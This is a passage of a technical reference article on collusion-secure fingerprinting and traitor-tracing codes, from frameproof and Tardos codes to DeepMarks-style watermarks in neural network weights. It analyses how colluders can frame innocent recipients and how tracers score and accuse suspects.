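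Finding the culprit can also take a lot of computation. According to the entry *Identifiable parent property (IPP) code* in the online reference Error Correction Zoo, the tracer can identify a parent by examining every possible coalition of size $c$. With 1,000 recipients, there are about eight trillion coalitions of five. Looking for the nearest codeword would be much faster, but in an IPP code it can implicate an innocent recipient. For example, the word 001 is one mark away from both A's codeword and B's, although B and C can make it without A.

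*Traceability codes* make the quick method safe. They guarantee that at least one colluder's codeword is strictly nearer to the recovered word than any innocent recipient's. If $L$ is the number of marks and $D$ the smallest number of places in which two codewords differ, it is enough that

$$D>L\left(1-\frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

For coalitions of five, the developer can use the polynomials from the frameproof construction, with degree at most one modulo 37, and evaluate them at 26 points. This serves 1,369 recipients, any two of whom agree in at most one place. If five colluders combine their marks into a word, at least one of them must have supplied six or more of the 26 marks. An innocent recipient matches each colluder in at most one place, and so matches the word in at most five. The tracer therefore accuses whoever matches the word in the most places. A frameproof code for about as many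 recipients needs only eleven marks with eleven states each.

These codes form a hierarchy. Staddon and colleagues proved that every traceability code has the identifiable parent property (IPP). Every IPP code is secure frameproof, because two disjoint coalitions that could make the same word would have no common member to identify. The table compares the four kinds of code for coalitions of up to five. Its last column gives the number of marks a developer must add to multiply the number of recipients by about $q$, the number of states per mark. The figures apply when $q$ is large and colluders can write only marks they hold. The IPP figure is $\lfloor(c/2+1)^2\rfloor-1$ marks for coalitions of up to $c$, from Alon and Stav's *New bounds on parent-identifying codes*.

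| Code | Guarantee for an innocent recipient | Fewest states per mark | Marks per factor of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameproof | Colluders cannot release the recipient's exact codeword | 2 | 5 |
| Secure frameproof | Colluders also cannot release a word that a group of innocent recipients could have made | 2 | at least 9 |
| IPP | The tracer can always name someone who is certainly guilty | 6 | 11 |
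| Traceability | The nearest codeword always belongs to a colluder | 6 | 25 with polynomials |

Six states are necessary for a traceability code but may not be enough. Panoui cites a proof by Blackburn, Etzion and Ng that, with 23 or more states, the number of recipients in a traceability code against coalitions of five can grow exponentially with the code's length.

### When colluders can write marks they do not hold

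Chor, Fiat and Naor introduced traceability codes in 1994 for encrypted broadcasts such as pay television. In their scheme, as Panoui describes it, each subscriber's smartcard holds one decryption key from each of several sets, and these keys serve as the marks. A pirate card needs a working key from every set, and the colluders cannot invent keys, so the rule that they can write only marks they hold is reasonable here.

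Marks in a model may not work this way, because colluders who average their copies can write symbols that none of them had and can make marks unreadable. Panoui shows that either ability alone rules out IPP and traceability codes for more than two recipients. In the example with 000, 011 and 102, any two of the three recipients can release 00?, so the tracer again has three suspects. Billet and Phan refer to this limitation in *Efficient Traitor Tracing from Collusion Secure Codes* when they call IPP codes "resilient in a restricted attack model".

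Unreadable marks do not help colluders frame anyone under a frameproof code, because a registered codeword contains no "?". For secure frameproof codes under the narrow-sense rule, unreadable marks can matter once marks have four or more states, although Panoui states that they never do. Suppose four recipients have a single mark each and hold 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first two cannot write a symbol that the last two can also write, so the code is 2-secure frameproof. But either pair can leave the mark unreadable, and then the tracer cannot tell the pairs apart. This problem does not arise with bits, because neither coalition can detect a position that separates the two.

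Writing each symbol as a block of bits solves this problem for frameproof codes, but it cannot preserve traceability, because Boneh and Shaw's impossibility result applies to every fixed binary code.

The 26-mark traceability code can fail badly if colluders can write any symbol in the positions they detect. Any two of its codewords agree in at most one place, so five colluders can detect at least 25 of the 26 positions. If they also know an innocent recipient's codeword, they can copy at least 25 of that person's marks, and a tracer who looks for the nearest codeword will accuse the innocent recipient.

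## Randomised codes that bound the chance of accusing an innocent

A tracer using a fixed binary code cannot always name a culprit, because two colluders who know a third recipient's marks can release a word that any two of the three could have made. If the developer draws the code at random and keeps it secret, the colluders can only guess the third recipient's marks. With enough marks, the chance of a correct guess becomes as small as the developer wants.

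Boneh and Shaw called such a code a *c-secure code with ε-error*. When at most $c$ recipients collude, the tracer names at least one of them and nobody else, except with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

### A staircase of marks in a secret order

Boneh and Shaw's basic code works against coalitions of any size. The developer divides the marks into blocks of $d$, with one block fewer than there are recipients. Within a block, all of a recipient's marks are the same. For four recipients, the codewords form a staircase.

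| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| B | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| C | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
| D | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

The developer then shuffles the positions into the same secret order for every recipient. When a copy leaks, the tracer undoes the shuffle and counts the 1s in each block.

A and D are the easy cases. Only A has 1s in block 1, so under the marking assumption a single 1 there proves that A took part. Likewise, a single 0 in block 3 proves that D took part.

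To check B, the tracer compares blocks 1 and 2, because B is the only recipient whose marks differ between them. Suppose A, C and D collude to frame B. They can pick out block 3 because C has 1s there. In both blocks 1 and 2, A has 1s while C and D have 0s, so the colluders cannot tell which of the two a position belongs to. To reproduce B's codeword, they would need to write 0s in block 1 and 1s in block 2. Wherever they put their 1s, about half will land in each block.

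The tracer therefore accuses B only if block 1 has suspiciously few of the 1s. If the two blocks contain $k$ 1s between them and there are $n$ recipients, the tracer accuses B when block 1 has fewer than

$$\frac{k}{2}-\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}}.$$

If B is innocent, a standard bound on random sampling limits the chance of such a shortfall to $\varepsilon/2n$. The tracer applies the same test to C, using blocks 2 and 3.

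Boneh and Shaw set the number of marks in each block to $d=2n^2\ln(2n/\varepsilon)$. For four recipients and a 1% chance of error, each block has about 214 marks and the whole code about 642. If A, C and D collude and write 1s at half of the 428 positions they cannot tell apart, about 107 of those 1s will fall in block 1. The tracer accuses B, who is innocent, if block 1 contains 80 or fewer 1s. The proof bounds the chance of this at one in 800, and the true figure is below one in a million.

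The colluders can't all escape either. For A and D to avoid blame, block 1 must have no 1s and block 3 must have 214. Block 2 can then have at most 13, or the tracer accuses B. But even with 13, the tracer accuses C, who would be safe only if at least 86 of the 227 1s in blocks 2 and 3 were in block 2. Every recovered word therefore leads to an accusation, and if the tracer accuses nobody innocent, it must have accused a colluder.

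The code tolerates no damage at either end of the staircase. If B, C and D merge their copies and one of their shared 0s in block 1 accidentally becomes a 1, the tracer will accuse A, who is innocent.

For four recipients, the formula gives more marks than necessary, and the same argument works with 40 per block. But the code's total length is roughly $2n^3\ln(2n/\varepsilon)$, or about 24 billion marks for 1,000 recipients and a 1% chance of error. Peikert, shelat and Smith proved in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* that this growth is unavoidable for the staircase code. In their attack, all but one recipient collude, and the colluders write 1s with a probability that rises gradually from one block to the next. If the blocks are too short, the tracer cannot distinguish any step from random variation. Several coalitions, each missing a different recipient, could then easily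 have made the same word, so the tracer may accuse the one recipient who did not collude.

Boneh and Shaw shortened the code in the same way as their frameproof code. Each recipient gets a secret random sequence of symbols, and the developer writes each symbol as a codeword from a small staircase code. The tracer uses each small staircase to find a symbol that a colluder had, then accuses the recipient whose sequence matches the most of these symbols. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, give the length as proportional to $c^4\log(1/\varepsilon)\log(n/\varepsilon)$. The length grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients, but a code for 1,000 recipients and coalitions of five still requires several million marks.

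### Tardos's secret biases

Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code in 2003. *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (Tardos, 2008), the journal version, describes the code's length as approximately the square root of Boneh and Shaw's.

For each position, the developer draws a secret *bias* $p$, then independently sets each recipient's mark there to 1 with probability $p$. The biases come from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so about two in five lie below 0.1 or above 0.9. Tardos excludes values within $1/(300c)$ of either end.

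The tracer scores every recipient at each position and adds up the scores. Matching the leaked copy on a rare symbol adds more to a recipient's score than matching it on a common one, because fewer recipients have the rare symbol. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives the symmetric version of the score in full. Let $q$ be the probability of the symbol that the tracer recovered. A recipient who has that symbol gains $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, and a recipient who does not loses $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With a bias of 0.1, the scores are as follows.

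| Recovered mark | Recipient has a 1 | Recipient has a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1/3 |
| 0 | −3 | +1/3 |

Suppose the tracer recovers a 1. An innocent recipient has a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 0 with probability 0.9, so the expected score is

$$0.1\times 3-0.9\times\tfrac13=0.$$

If the recovered mark is 0, the expected score is again zero. This is true for every bias and, as *Optimal sequential fingerprinting* (2015) points out, for every colluder strategy. The colluders can choose what to write, but they neither saw nor influenced the random draws that produced the innocent recipient's marks.

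An innocent recipient's expected score is zero, but their actual score can be higher by chance, so the tracer accuses only recipients whose totals exceed a threshold. Tardos's original version scores only the positions where the recovered mark is 1. It uses $m=100c^2k$ marks and a threshold of $z=20ck$, where $k$ is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounded up.

The proof that an innocent recipient stays below the threshold is short. Let $S$ be the innocent recipient's total and let $\alpha=1/(10c)$. The score at each position has mean zero and variance one, and from this one can show that

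$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha S}\right]\le e^{\alpha^2 m}=e^{k}.$$

If the total $S$ exceeds the threshold $z$, then $e^{\alpha S}$ exceeds $e^{\alpha z}=e^{2k}$. A positive quantity whose average is at most $e^k$ exceeds $e^{2k}$ with probability at most $e^{-k}$, so the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient is at most $e^{-k}\le\varepsilon$. To keep the chance of accusing any innocent one among $n$ recipients below $\varepsilon$, the developer replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/n$, which makes the code length proportional to $c^2\log(n/\varepsilon)$.

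Blayer and Tassa state this result for coalitions of any size. If ten recipients collude against a code meant for five, the tracer may catch none of them, but innocent recipients are no less safe. A fixed code can fail much worse when the coalition is too large, because the tracer may be certain that an innocent person is guilty.

The proof also does not use the marking assumption. It requires only that, given the biases, the leaked copy's marks are independent of the innocent recipient's codeword. So, unlike a frameproof code's guarantee, the bound on false accusations still holds if merging several models flips marks on which all the colluders agree.

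### Catching the colluders

The other half of the guarantee, that the tracer catches at least one colluder, depends on the marking assumption. Where all the colluders have the same mark, they cannot change it, so all their scores rise, and they rise a lot if the mark is rare. Where their marks differ, they can try to lower their scores by writing the more common symbol, but they don't know for certain which one that is.

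Colluders who don't know the biases can't lower their scores as much as colluders who do. Suppose that half the biases are 0.1 and half are 0.9, and that two colluders write a 0 wherever their copies differ. Their combined symmetric score averages 0.12 per mark where the bias is 0.1 and 1.08 where it is 0.9, so the overall average is 0.6. They get the same average if they always write a 1 or flip a coin. If they knew the biases, they could write whichever symbol is more common at each position and bring the average down to 0.12. Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009), in *Worst Case Attacks Against Binary Probabilistic Traitor Tracing Codes*, therefore require both the biases and the codewords to stay secret. Colluders who learn the biases find it easier to escape but no easier to frame a recipient whose codeword they don't know.

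With Tardos's distribution of biases, the colluders' combined symmetric score averages about $2/\pi$ (0.64) per mark. Over $m$ marks, the $c$ colluders' totals average about $2m/(\pi c)$ each, while an innocent recipient's total varies randomly by about $\sqrt m$. For the colluders' average to be clearly larger than this variation, $m$ has to grow with $c^2$.

For 1,000 recipients, coalitions of five and at most a 1% chance of accusing anyone innocent, Tardos's constants give 30,000 marks and a threshold of 1,200. An innocent recipient's total has a standard deviation of at most 173, so the threshold is about seven standard deviations above the mean. The colluders' totals average roughly 2,000.

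Those constants keep the chance of missing every colluder below one in a million, far less than the chance of accusing somebody innocent. Blayer and Tassa argue that developers should instead accept a higher chance of missing the colluders than of accusing an innocent person, because someone who leaks repeatedly will probably get caught eventually. Even if the tracer misses three leaks in four, the first success comes on the fourth leak on average. By allowing more misses and tightening the proof, they cut the code to about a quarter of its length, and in simulations they could usually replace the constant 100 with less than 8. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, shortened the code about fivefold by treating the totals as following a bell curve. The symmetric score shortens it further. Simone and Škorić (2011), in *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing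 attack on non-binary Tardos codes*, give a formula that, for bits, requires about $4.9\,c^2\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ marks if the tracer can tolerate an even chance of missing a given colluder.

| Code for 1,000 recipients, coalitions of up to five, 1% error | Marks |
|---|---|
| Staircase code | 24 billion |
| Sequences of small staircase codes | several million |
| Tardos, original constants | 30,000 |
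| Tardos, constant from Blayer and Tassa's simulations | about 2,400 |
| Tardos, symmetric score and bell-curve approximation | about 1,400 |

Peikert and colleagues proved a lower bound on code length proportional to $c^2\log(1/c\varepsilon)$, but only for codes in which the number of different patterns of marks across recipients is small compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Tardos proved a more general bound, which shows that the length of his code is within a constant factor of the shortest possible for reasonable error probabilities.

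### Attacks that raise the rate of false accusations

The bound on false accusations holds for the threshold in Tardos's proof. A developer who can fit only a short code into a model may have to lower that threshold to catch anyone. If colluders reduce their own scores, the developer must either let them go or set a threshold that more innocent recipients will exceed by chance.

When marks are bits and the biases follow Tardos's distribution, the colluders cannot change their average combined score. They have more control over it when marks have three or more states. In Simone and Škorić's attack, the colluders count how many of them have each symbol at a position, then write the symbol that would add least to their combined score on average. Depending on how the developer draws the biases, this can amount to a majority vote or to choosing the symbol that the fewest colluders have. In the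 limit of long codes, no other attack that follows the narrow-sense rule produces a higher rate of false accusations.

The effect depends heavily on the distribution of the biases. For some distributions, the colluders' average score becomes negative, and no code length is enough to catch them. Simone and Škorić identify a range of distributions that developers should stay within.

The accuracy of the bell curve also depends on the attack. Simone and Škorić calculated the exact probabilities for codes meant to accuse a given innocent recipient at most once in ten billion cases. In one example with three states and seven colluders, a small change in the bias distribution switched the best attack from majority to minority voting. Under majority voting, high scores among innocent recipients were rarer than the bell curve predicts, down to probabilities below $10^{-17}$. Under minority voting,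 they were more common than predicted at probabilities below about $10^{-8}$. A developer who used the bell curve to set a threshold for one in ten billion would then accuse innocent people more often than intended.

The attack does not let the colluders choose their victim. An innocent recipient's expected score is still zero, and the attack only makes it more likely that someone exceeds the threshold by chance.

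### When somebody learns an innocent recipient's codeword

Colluders who know an innocent recipient's codeword can frame that recipient by writing the victim's mark at each position where their copies differ. In the earlier example of a 30,000-mark code with a threshold of 1,200, five colluders who do this give the victim a total of about 6,600. Their own totals fall to about 660 each, because the victim's marks also tend to indicate which symbol is common. The tracer accuses the victim and usually none of the colluders. Even a quarter of the victim's marks would be enough to put the victim over the threshold.

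The staircase code fails too. In the example with four recipients, A, C and D can use B's codeword to tell which positions belong to block 1 and which to block 2, and then reproduce that codeword exactly. A frameproof code would prevent this even if the colluders had the whole codebook, provided the marking assumption held.

The developer knows all the codewords in these schemes, so recipients have to trust the developer as well as each other. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) shows that a dishonest developer can frame a recipient without forging a copy, by waiting for a real leak and then lying about the biases used to generate the codewords.

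This works because an innocent recipient agrees with the leaked copy at most positions, about 75% of them if the colluders copy each mark from a randomly chosen member. With the true biases, these agreements mostly involve common symbols and add little to the recipient's score, while the rarer disagreements subtract more, so the total averages zero. If the developer replaces a true bias with a freshly drawn one, a common symbol may appear to be rare. On average, an agreement then adds exactly as much as a disagreement subtracts, so the recipient's total is positive on average because agreements are more frequent.

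Charpentier and colleagues tested this with 1,000 marks and three colluders. They picked ten innocent recipients at random and found that replacing 20% to 30% of the biases raised the innocent recipients' totals above the colluders' original totals. A judge who inspected the false biases would find nothing wrong, because they follow the published distribution. The judge could ask for the codebook, but the developer could alter the other recipients' codewords to fit. To expose the lie, the judge would have to ask other innocent recipients for their copies.

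Their remedy is to fix the biases publicly and hide most of the codeword from the developer. For each position, the developer prepares a list of encrypted 0s and 1s in the proportion that the bias requires, and publishes it in a directory that nobody can alter. The recipient picks an item without seeing the list's contents, and the developer doesn't learn which item it was. The developer later learns roughly half of each recipient's marks, but the recipient doesn't know which half. Those marks are enough to draw up a list of suspects when a copy leaks. A judge then obtains the remaining marks and can decide the case from those alone, so the developer can't frame anyone using the half it knows.

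This also limits the damage if an employee leaks the developer's records, since they contain only half of each codeword. The scheme needs about twice as many marks, and the developer has to insert marks into a file without seeing them, which requires encryption that permits arithmetic on encrypted data. Such protocols can send far more data than the file contains. *Communication Optimal Tardos-Based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* reduces the total to nearly the size of the file, at least for large files, which matters if the file holds billions of weights.

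### Checking a codeword without tracing

A developer does not need scores if every copy must present a valid codeword to run, as in *Randomized Frameproof Codes*. The code must then prevent colluders from presenting someone else's codeword.

A randomised frameproof code allows a small probability of error. For any given coalition of at most $c$ recipients, the probability that its feasible set contains any outsider's codeword must be at most $\varepsilon$. An easier requirement, that colluders are merely unlikely to hit on a valid codeword, would take very few marks per recipient, because it relies only on the colluders not knowing the codebook.

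Suppose the developer wants protection from coalitions of five and sets each mark to 1 with probability one in six, as in Dalai and colleagues' random codes. With 166 marks, the chance that a given coalition could frame any of 1,000 recipients is below 1%. For a million recipients, 266 marks are enough. The polynomial codes described earlier never fail, and they need 121 marks for at least 1,000 recipients and 483 for at least a million, so randomness saves marks only in the larger case. For very long codes and coalitions of five, *Randomized Frameproof Codes* reports a length about a quarter of the shortest then known to be possible without randomness.

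If the codebook leaks, the protection depends on whether the colluders chose each other before seeing it. If five recipients had already decided to collude, then in at least 99% of cases the codebook will not help them frame an outsider, because no outsider's codeword is in their feasible set. But someone who sees the codebook first can search it for a coalition that can frame a chosen victim. With 1,000 recipients, there are so many possible coalitions that even a small unsafe fraction amounts to billions.

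The check also has to be fast, since it happens whenever someone uses a copy. *Randomized Frameproof Codes* speeds it up with linear codes. The codewords of a linear code all satisfy a fixed set of equations, so the program can check those instead of searching the codebook. This works well against coalitions of two, but three colluders can defeat any binary linear code by keeping the marks they share and writing the minority mark wherever their copies differ. The result is the sum of their three codewords in binary arithmetic without carrying, and in a linear code that sum is always another codeword. If that codeword belongs to a fourth recipient, the colluders have framed that person without knowing anything about the codebook.

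### Proving an accusation in court

In May 2003, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest recommended Boneh and Shaw's paper on a cryptography mailing list. Ian Grigg (2003) replied that such a scheme seemed far too complex to be useful in court. He doubted that anyone could prove the results to a judge or jury and expected the defence to "find an expert who will disagree". He added that the statistical approach might let people undermine the system by "poisoning the market with false leads".

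The developer can reasonably answer the complaint about complexity, because an expert can test an accusation without asking the court to follow the proof. The expert uses the biases to draw a million new codewords and scores each against the leaked copy. These codewords never belonged to anyone, so their scores show what luck alone can produce. In the 30,000-mark example, the highest of the million scores would typically be below 900, so luck would not plausibly explain a score of 2,000 for the accused recipient.

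The slides *Tardos fingerprinting code* propose setting the threshold with this kind of simulation. The probabilities are often too small to estimate by drawing codewords one after another, so the slides use a statistical method designed for rare events. *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2011) also uses a rare-event estimator, because the tracer doesn't know how many people colluded or what attack they used.

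The simulation rules out luck, but someone who had obtained the accused recipient's codeword could have produced the same high score deliberately to frame them. Grigg's worry about false leads is therefore justified whenever the codebook may have leaked. The developer would have to show who had access to the codebook, and that the biases are the ones used to make the copies.

A 1% error bound means that the tracer accuses somebody innocent in at most one leak in a hundred, but a court could also misread it as meaning that each accused person is 99% likely to be guilty. If the tracer catches a colluder in half of all leaks and accuses an innocent recipient in 1% of them, about 2% of accusations are false. If the coalitions are much larger than the developer planned for, the tracer may catch a colluder in only 1% of leaks, and as many as half of the accusations could be false.

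Grigg also asked what happens if somebody steals a copy. The stolen copy has the original recipient's marks, so the tracer will correctly identify whose copy it was but accuse the wrong person.

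## DeepMarks and other marks spread across the weights

The codes described so far assume that each mark has its own place in the file. A developer could give each mark its own weight in a neural network, but colluders who compared their copies would see which weights differ and could set each one as they liked. The developer can instead spread each mark over many weights, so that each weight holds part of many marks. Colluders will still see that their copies differ, but they can't tell which part of a difference belongs to which mark.

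Liu, Trappe and colleagues (2005) used this method for images and video in *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing*. They argued that it can stop attackers from changing individual marks at will, which makes averaging the more practical attack. Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) applied it to neural network weights in *DeepMarks* and knew of no earlier work on fingerprinting networks.

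### Writing marks along secret directions

Chen and colleagues start with the weights of one layer, arranged as a list $\mathbf{w}$. To write $v$ marks, the developer multiplies this list by a secret random matrix $\mathbf{X}$, which mixes the weights into $v$ numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with $v$ dimensions. The developer also chooses $v$ secret directions $\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_v$ in that space, all at right angles to each other. The distance of the point along $\mathbf{u}_i$ gives the $i$th mark: $+1$ means 1 and $-1$ means 0. Recipient $j$'s fingerprint is therefore

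$$\mathbf{f}_j=\sum_{i=1}^{v}b_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i,\qquad b_{ij}=\pm1.$$

To write the fingerprint, the developer trains the finished network a little more, with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+\gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{f}_j-\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_0$ penalises errors on the network's normal task. The other term is the mean squared difference between the fingerprint in the weights and the intended one, and $\gamma$ sets how much that difference counts. To read the marks from a leaked copy, the developer multiplies its weights by $\mathbf{X}$ and measures the result along each secret direction. The developer needs white-box access to the copy but does not need the unmarked original.

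### Why averaging acts like a logical AND

Reading the marks involves only multiplication and addition, so if colluders average their weights, the tracer reads the average of their marks. Where every colluder has a 1, the average is $+1$. If one of $K$ colluders has a 0, the average drops to $1-2/K$, which is zero for two colluders and 0.6 for five. Chen and colleagues read a mark as 1 only if its value is above 0.85. The recovered word is therefore the logical AND of the colluders' codewords, with a 1 only where all of them have a 1.

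This stops working when there are too many colluders or their copies are mixed too unevenly. With 14 equal colluders, a single 0 among thirteen 1s gives 0.857, which the tracer reads as a 1. The tracer also misses the 0s of a colluder whose copy makes up less than 7.5% of the mixture, wherever everyone else has a 1. Liu, Trappe and colleagues acknowledge that many 1s can outweigh a few 0s.

As long as the AND rule holds, the tracer can identify a coalition if no other coalition produces the same AND. Liu, Trappe and colleagues build codes with this property from *balanced incomplete block designs*. Such a design arranges $v$ points into blocks of $k$ points each, so that any two points appear together in the same number of blocks. Their codes use designs in which that number is one. Each point is a mark and each block is a recipient, who gets a 0 on the points of their own block and a 1 everywhere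 else. The design provides

$$\frac{v(v-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

recipients, and the tracer can identify every member of a coalition of up to $k-1$.

The proof relies on the fact that two blocks share at most one point, because no pair of points appears in more than one block. The blocks of $k-1$ colluders can therefore cover at most $k-1$ of the $k$ points in an outsider's block. At a point they miss, the outsider has a 0 and every colluder has a 1, so the AND is 1. This proves that the outsider did not take part.

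The same argument shows that the code is $(k-1)$-frameproof in Boneh and Shaw's sense. Even if the colluders could set their detectable marks one at a time, they could not change the 1 they all share into the outsider's 0.

### Seven recipients on the Fano plane

The smallest useful example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines of three points each. Any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method by assigning each recipient a line, with a 0 at each point on it and a 1 at every other point.

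| Recipient | Points on the recipient's line | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 0010111 |
| B | 1, 3, 6 | 0101101 |
| C | 1, 5, 7 | 0111010 |
| D | 2, 3, 5 | 1001011 |
| E | 2, 6, 7 | 1011100 |
| F | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
| G | 4, 5, 6 | 1110001 |

Chen and colleagues considered only averaging, so the following analysis of framing is this reference's own calculation.

Two colluders cannot frame anyone. If A and B collude, their lines meet at point 1, so both have a 0 there, while D, E, F and G have a 1. C also has a 0 at point 1, but it has 0s at points 5 and 7 too, where A and B both have a 1. Every outsider therefore has a mark that A and B cannot produce. The same reasoning applies to any other pair.

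Three colluders can frame somebody if their lines do not all meet in one point and they can set each mark separately. A, B and D are one such group. Points 1, 2 and 3 each lie on two of their lines, so two colluders have a 0 there and one has a 1. Points 4, 5 and 6 each lie on one of their lines, so one colluder has a 0 there and two have a 1. All three have a 1 at point 7. If they write the minority value wherever their marks differ, they get 1110001, which is G's codeword. They do not need the codebook to do this. The same attack defeats binary linear codes, and these seven codewords are the nonzero words of such a code.

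Of the 35 possible groups of three, 28 can frame a fourth recipient in this way. In the other seven, such as A, B and C, the recipients' lines all meet at one point. All three recipients have a 0 at that point, where everyone else has a 1, so they cannot frame anyone.

Mixing the copies is not enough to frame G. Suppose A, B and D combine their weights in proportions $a$, $b$ and $d$, with $a+b+d=1$. At point 1, A and B have $-1$ and D has $+1$, so the mixture has the value

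$$d-a-b=2d-1.$$

This must be positive to match G's 1, so $d$ must exceed one half. Point 2 likewise requires $b$ to exceed one half, and point 3 requires the same of $a$. The three proportions sum to 1, so they cannot all exceed one half, and no mixture has G's codeword. With Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.85, each proportion would have to exceed 0.925.

An unmarked copy of the model would not help either if all its marks read as zero. The proportions $a$, $b$ and $d$ would no longer have to sum to 1, but their sum would have to be negative to satisfy the first three points and positive to satisfy point 7.

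G's protection from A, B and D therefore comes from how the developer writes the marks. If the colluders learned $\mathbf{X}$ and the secret directions, they could change one mark at a time and release a model carrying G's codeword.

### How rounding can make G a suspect

G can still come under suspicion by accident. If A, B and D average their copies equally, the seven values are $-\tfrac13$ at points 1 to 3, $\tfrac13$ at points 4 to 6, and 1 at point 7. Rounding with the 0.85 threshold gives the tracer 0000001. The AND of any three of A, B, D and G is this word, so the tracer has four suspects, including the innocent G.

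The tracer can avoid accusing G by using the unrounded values to score each recipient, adding the values where that recipient has a 1 and subtracting them where the recipient has a 0. A, B and D each score $\tfrac53$, while everyone else, including G, scores $-1$.

Colluders can also use negative proportions. Suppose A, B and D add B's and D's weights and subtract A's, which leaves one full copy of the underlying model. If the result still works, its marks have the values $1,1,-3,3,-1,-1,1$ and round to 1101001. This word differs in two places from each of the codewords of B, D and G. A tracer who accuses the nearest recipient and breaks ties at random would accuse G, who is innocent, one time in three. With the unrounded values, however, B and D each score 7 and G scores $-1$.

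### The DeepMarks experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their method on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR10). They used a design with 31 marks and 31 recipients that should withstand coalitions of up to five. Marking did not reduce accuracy, which went from 99.52% to 99.72% on MNIST and from 91.85% to 92.03% on CIFAR10.

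For each coalition size, they drew 10,000 random coalitions from the 31 recipients and averaged the copies. With up to five colluders, the tracer found all of them and accused nobody else, even after fine-tuning or pruning. With larger coalitions, false accusations rose and the share of colluders found fell, eventually settling at 19.35%. This is 6/31, the share a tracer would find on average by naming six of the 31 recipients at random.

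A smaller design with 13 marks and 13 recipients withstood three colluders, again as the theory predicts. The results were about the same for both networks, because the codes determine them once the marks are in place. This confirms that training embedded the marks accurately enough for the tracer to read their averages. The experiments did not test a coalition that tries to imitate someone else's marks.

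The 31-mark code also serves no more recipients per mark than the single-1 code, which serves 31 recipients with 31 marks and is frameproof against coalitions of any size. Liu, Trappe and colleagues make the same criticism of the seven-mark code. The 31-mark code does offer some protection against damage, since any two of its 31 codewords differ in ten marks, compared with two for the single-1 code.

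Larger block designs can have more recipients than marks, but other frameproof codes need fewer marks. For 1,000 recipients and coalitions of five, a block design needs at least 174 marks, while the polynomial code described earlier serves 1,331 recipients with 121 marks. Under exact averaging, any binary frameproof code also lets the tracer find every colluder.

### Giving each recipient a direction

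The developer can give each recipient a different secret direction instead of using a code. The tracer then measures how closely the leaked copy's weights align with each direction. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 recipients. It worked against three colluders, but with seven they found no threshold that would catch every colluder without accusing an innocent recipient. In their example, the tracer falsely accuses recipient 30.

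The method works better with many more dimensions. Let $\mathbf{d}_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}_K$ be the colluders' directions, each of length one and all at right angles. Their average is

$$\mathbf{m}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad |\mathbf{m}|=\sqrt{K\cdot\frac1{K^2}}=\frac1{\sqrt K}.$$

Let a recipient's score be the cosine of the angle between their direction and the average. This is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a colluder, the score is

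$$\frac{\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{m}}{|\mathbf{m}|}=\frac{1/K}{1/\sqrt K}=\frac1{\sqrt K}.$$

For an innocent recipient whose direction is at right angles to all the colluders' directions, the score is zero.

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine between two of them averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt D$. With five colluders and 10,000 dimensions, each colluder scores about 0.45, while a typical innocent recipient scores within 0.01 of zero. Among a million innocent recipients, the highest score would be about 0.05.

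As with Tardos's code, colluders who don't know an innocent recipient's secret direction can implicate that recipient only by chance, whatever attack they use.

Colluders who know the victim's direction still gain little by mixing their own copies. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the best mixture would typically give the victim a score of $\sqrt{K/D}$, or about 0.02. If the colluders can pick whichever of a million recipients is easiest to frame, they can reach about 0.06. To frame somebody convincingly, they have to write the victim's direction into the weights or obtain the victim's copy.

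In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) tested this kind of scoring on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They also put Tardos codes in the classifier's answers. As in DeepMarks, a secret matrix links the weights to the directions, and an extra training term writes the fingerprint. They used 1,000 dimensions and a layer of 73,728 weights, and did not round the values to bits, because rounding would add noise. They averaged random groups of up to six copies from a set of 100 marked copies. The scores separated the colluders from the innocent recipients well enough to accuse every colluder. Marking only the weights reduced accuracy from 97.64% to 97.53%.

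The same researchers then tried the method in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Collusion is easy in this setting because one person can join under several names and receive several copies. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, gave 100 participants separately marked copies throughout training. They chose a threshold of 0.11 to avoid false accusations. In 500 random coalitions of six, the tracer found all the colluders even after they averaged their copies and pruned the result heavily.

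That threshold may be too low for an accusation in court. If the tracer examined an unrelated model, each recipient's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the chance that at least one of 100 recipients exceeded 0.11 would be about 2.5%. Six colluders who contribute equally should each score about 0.41 before pruning, so the developer could raise the threshold after checking how far pruning lowers these scores.

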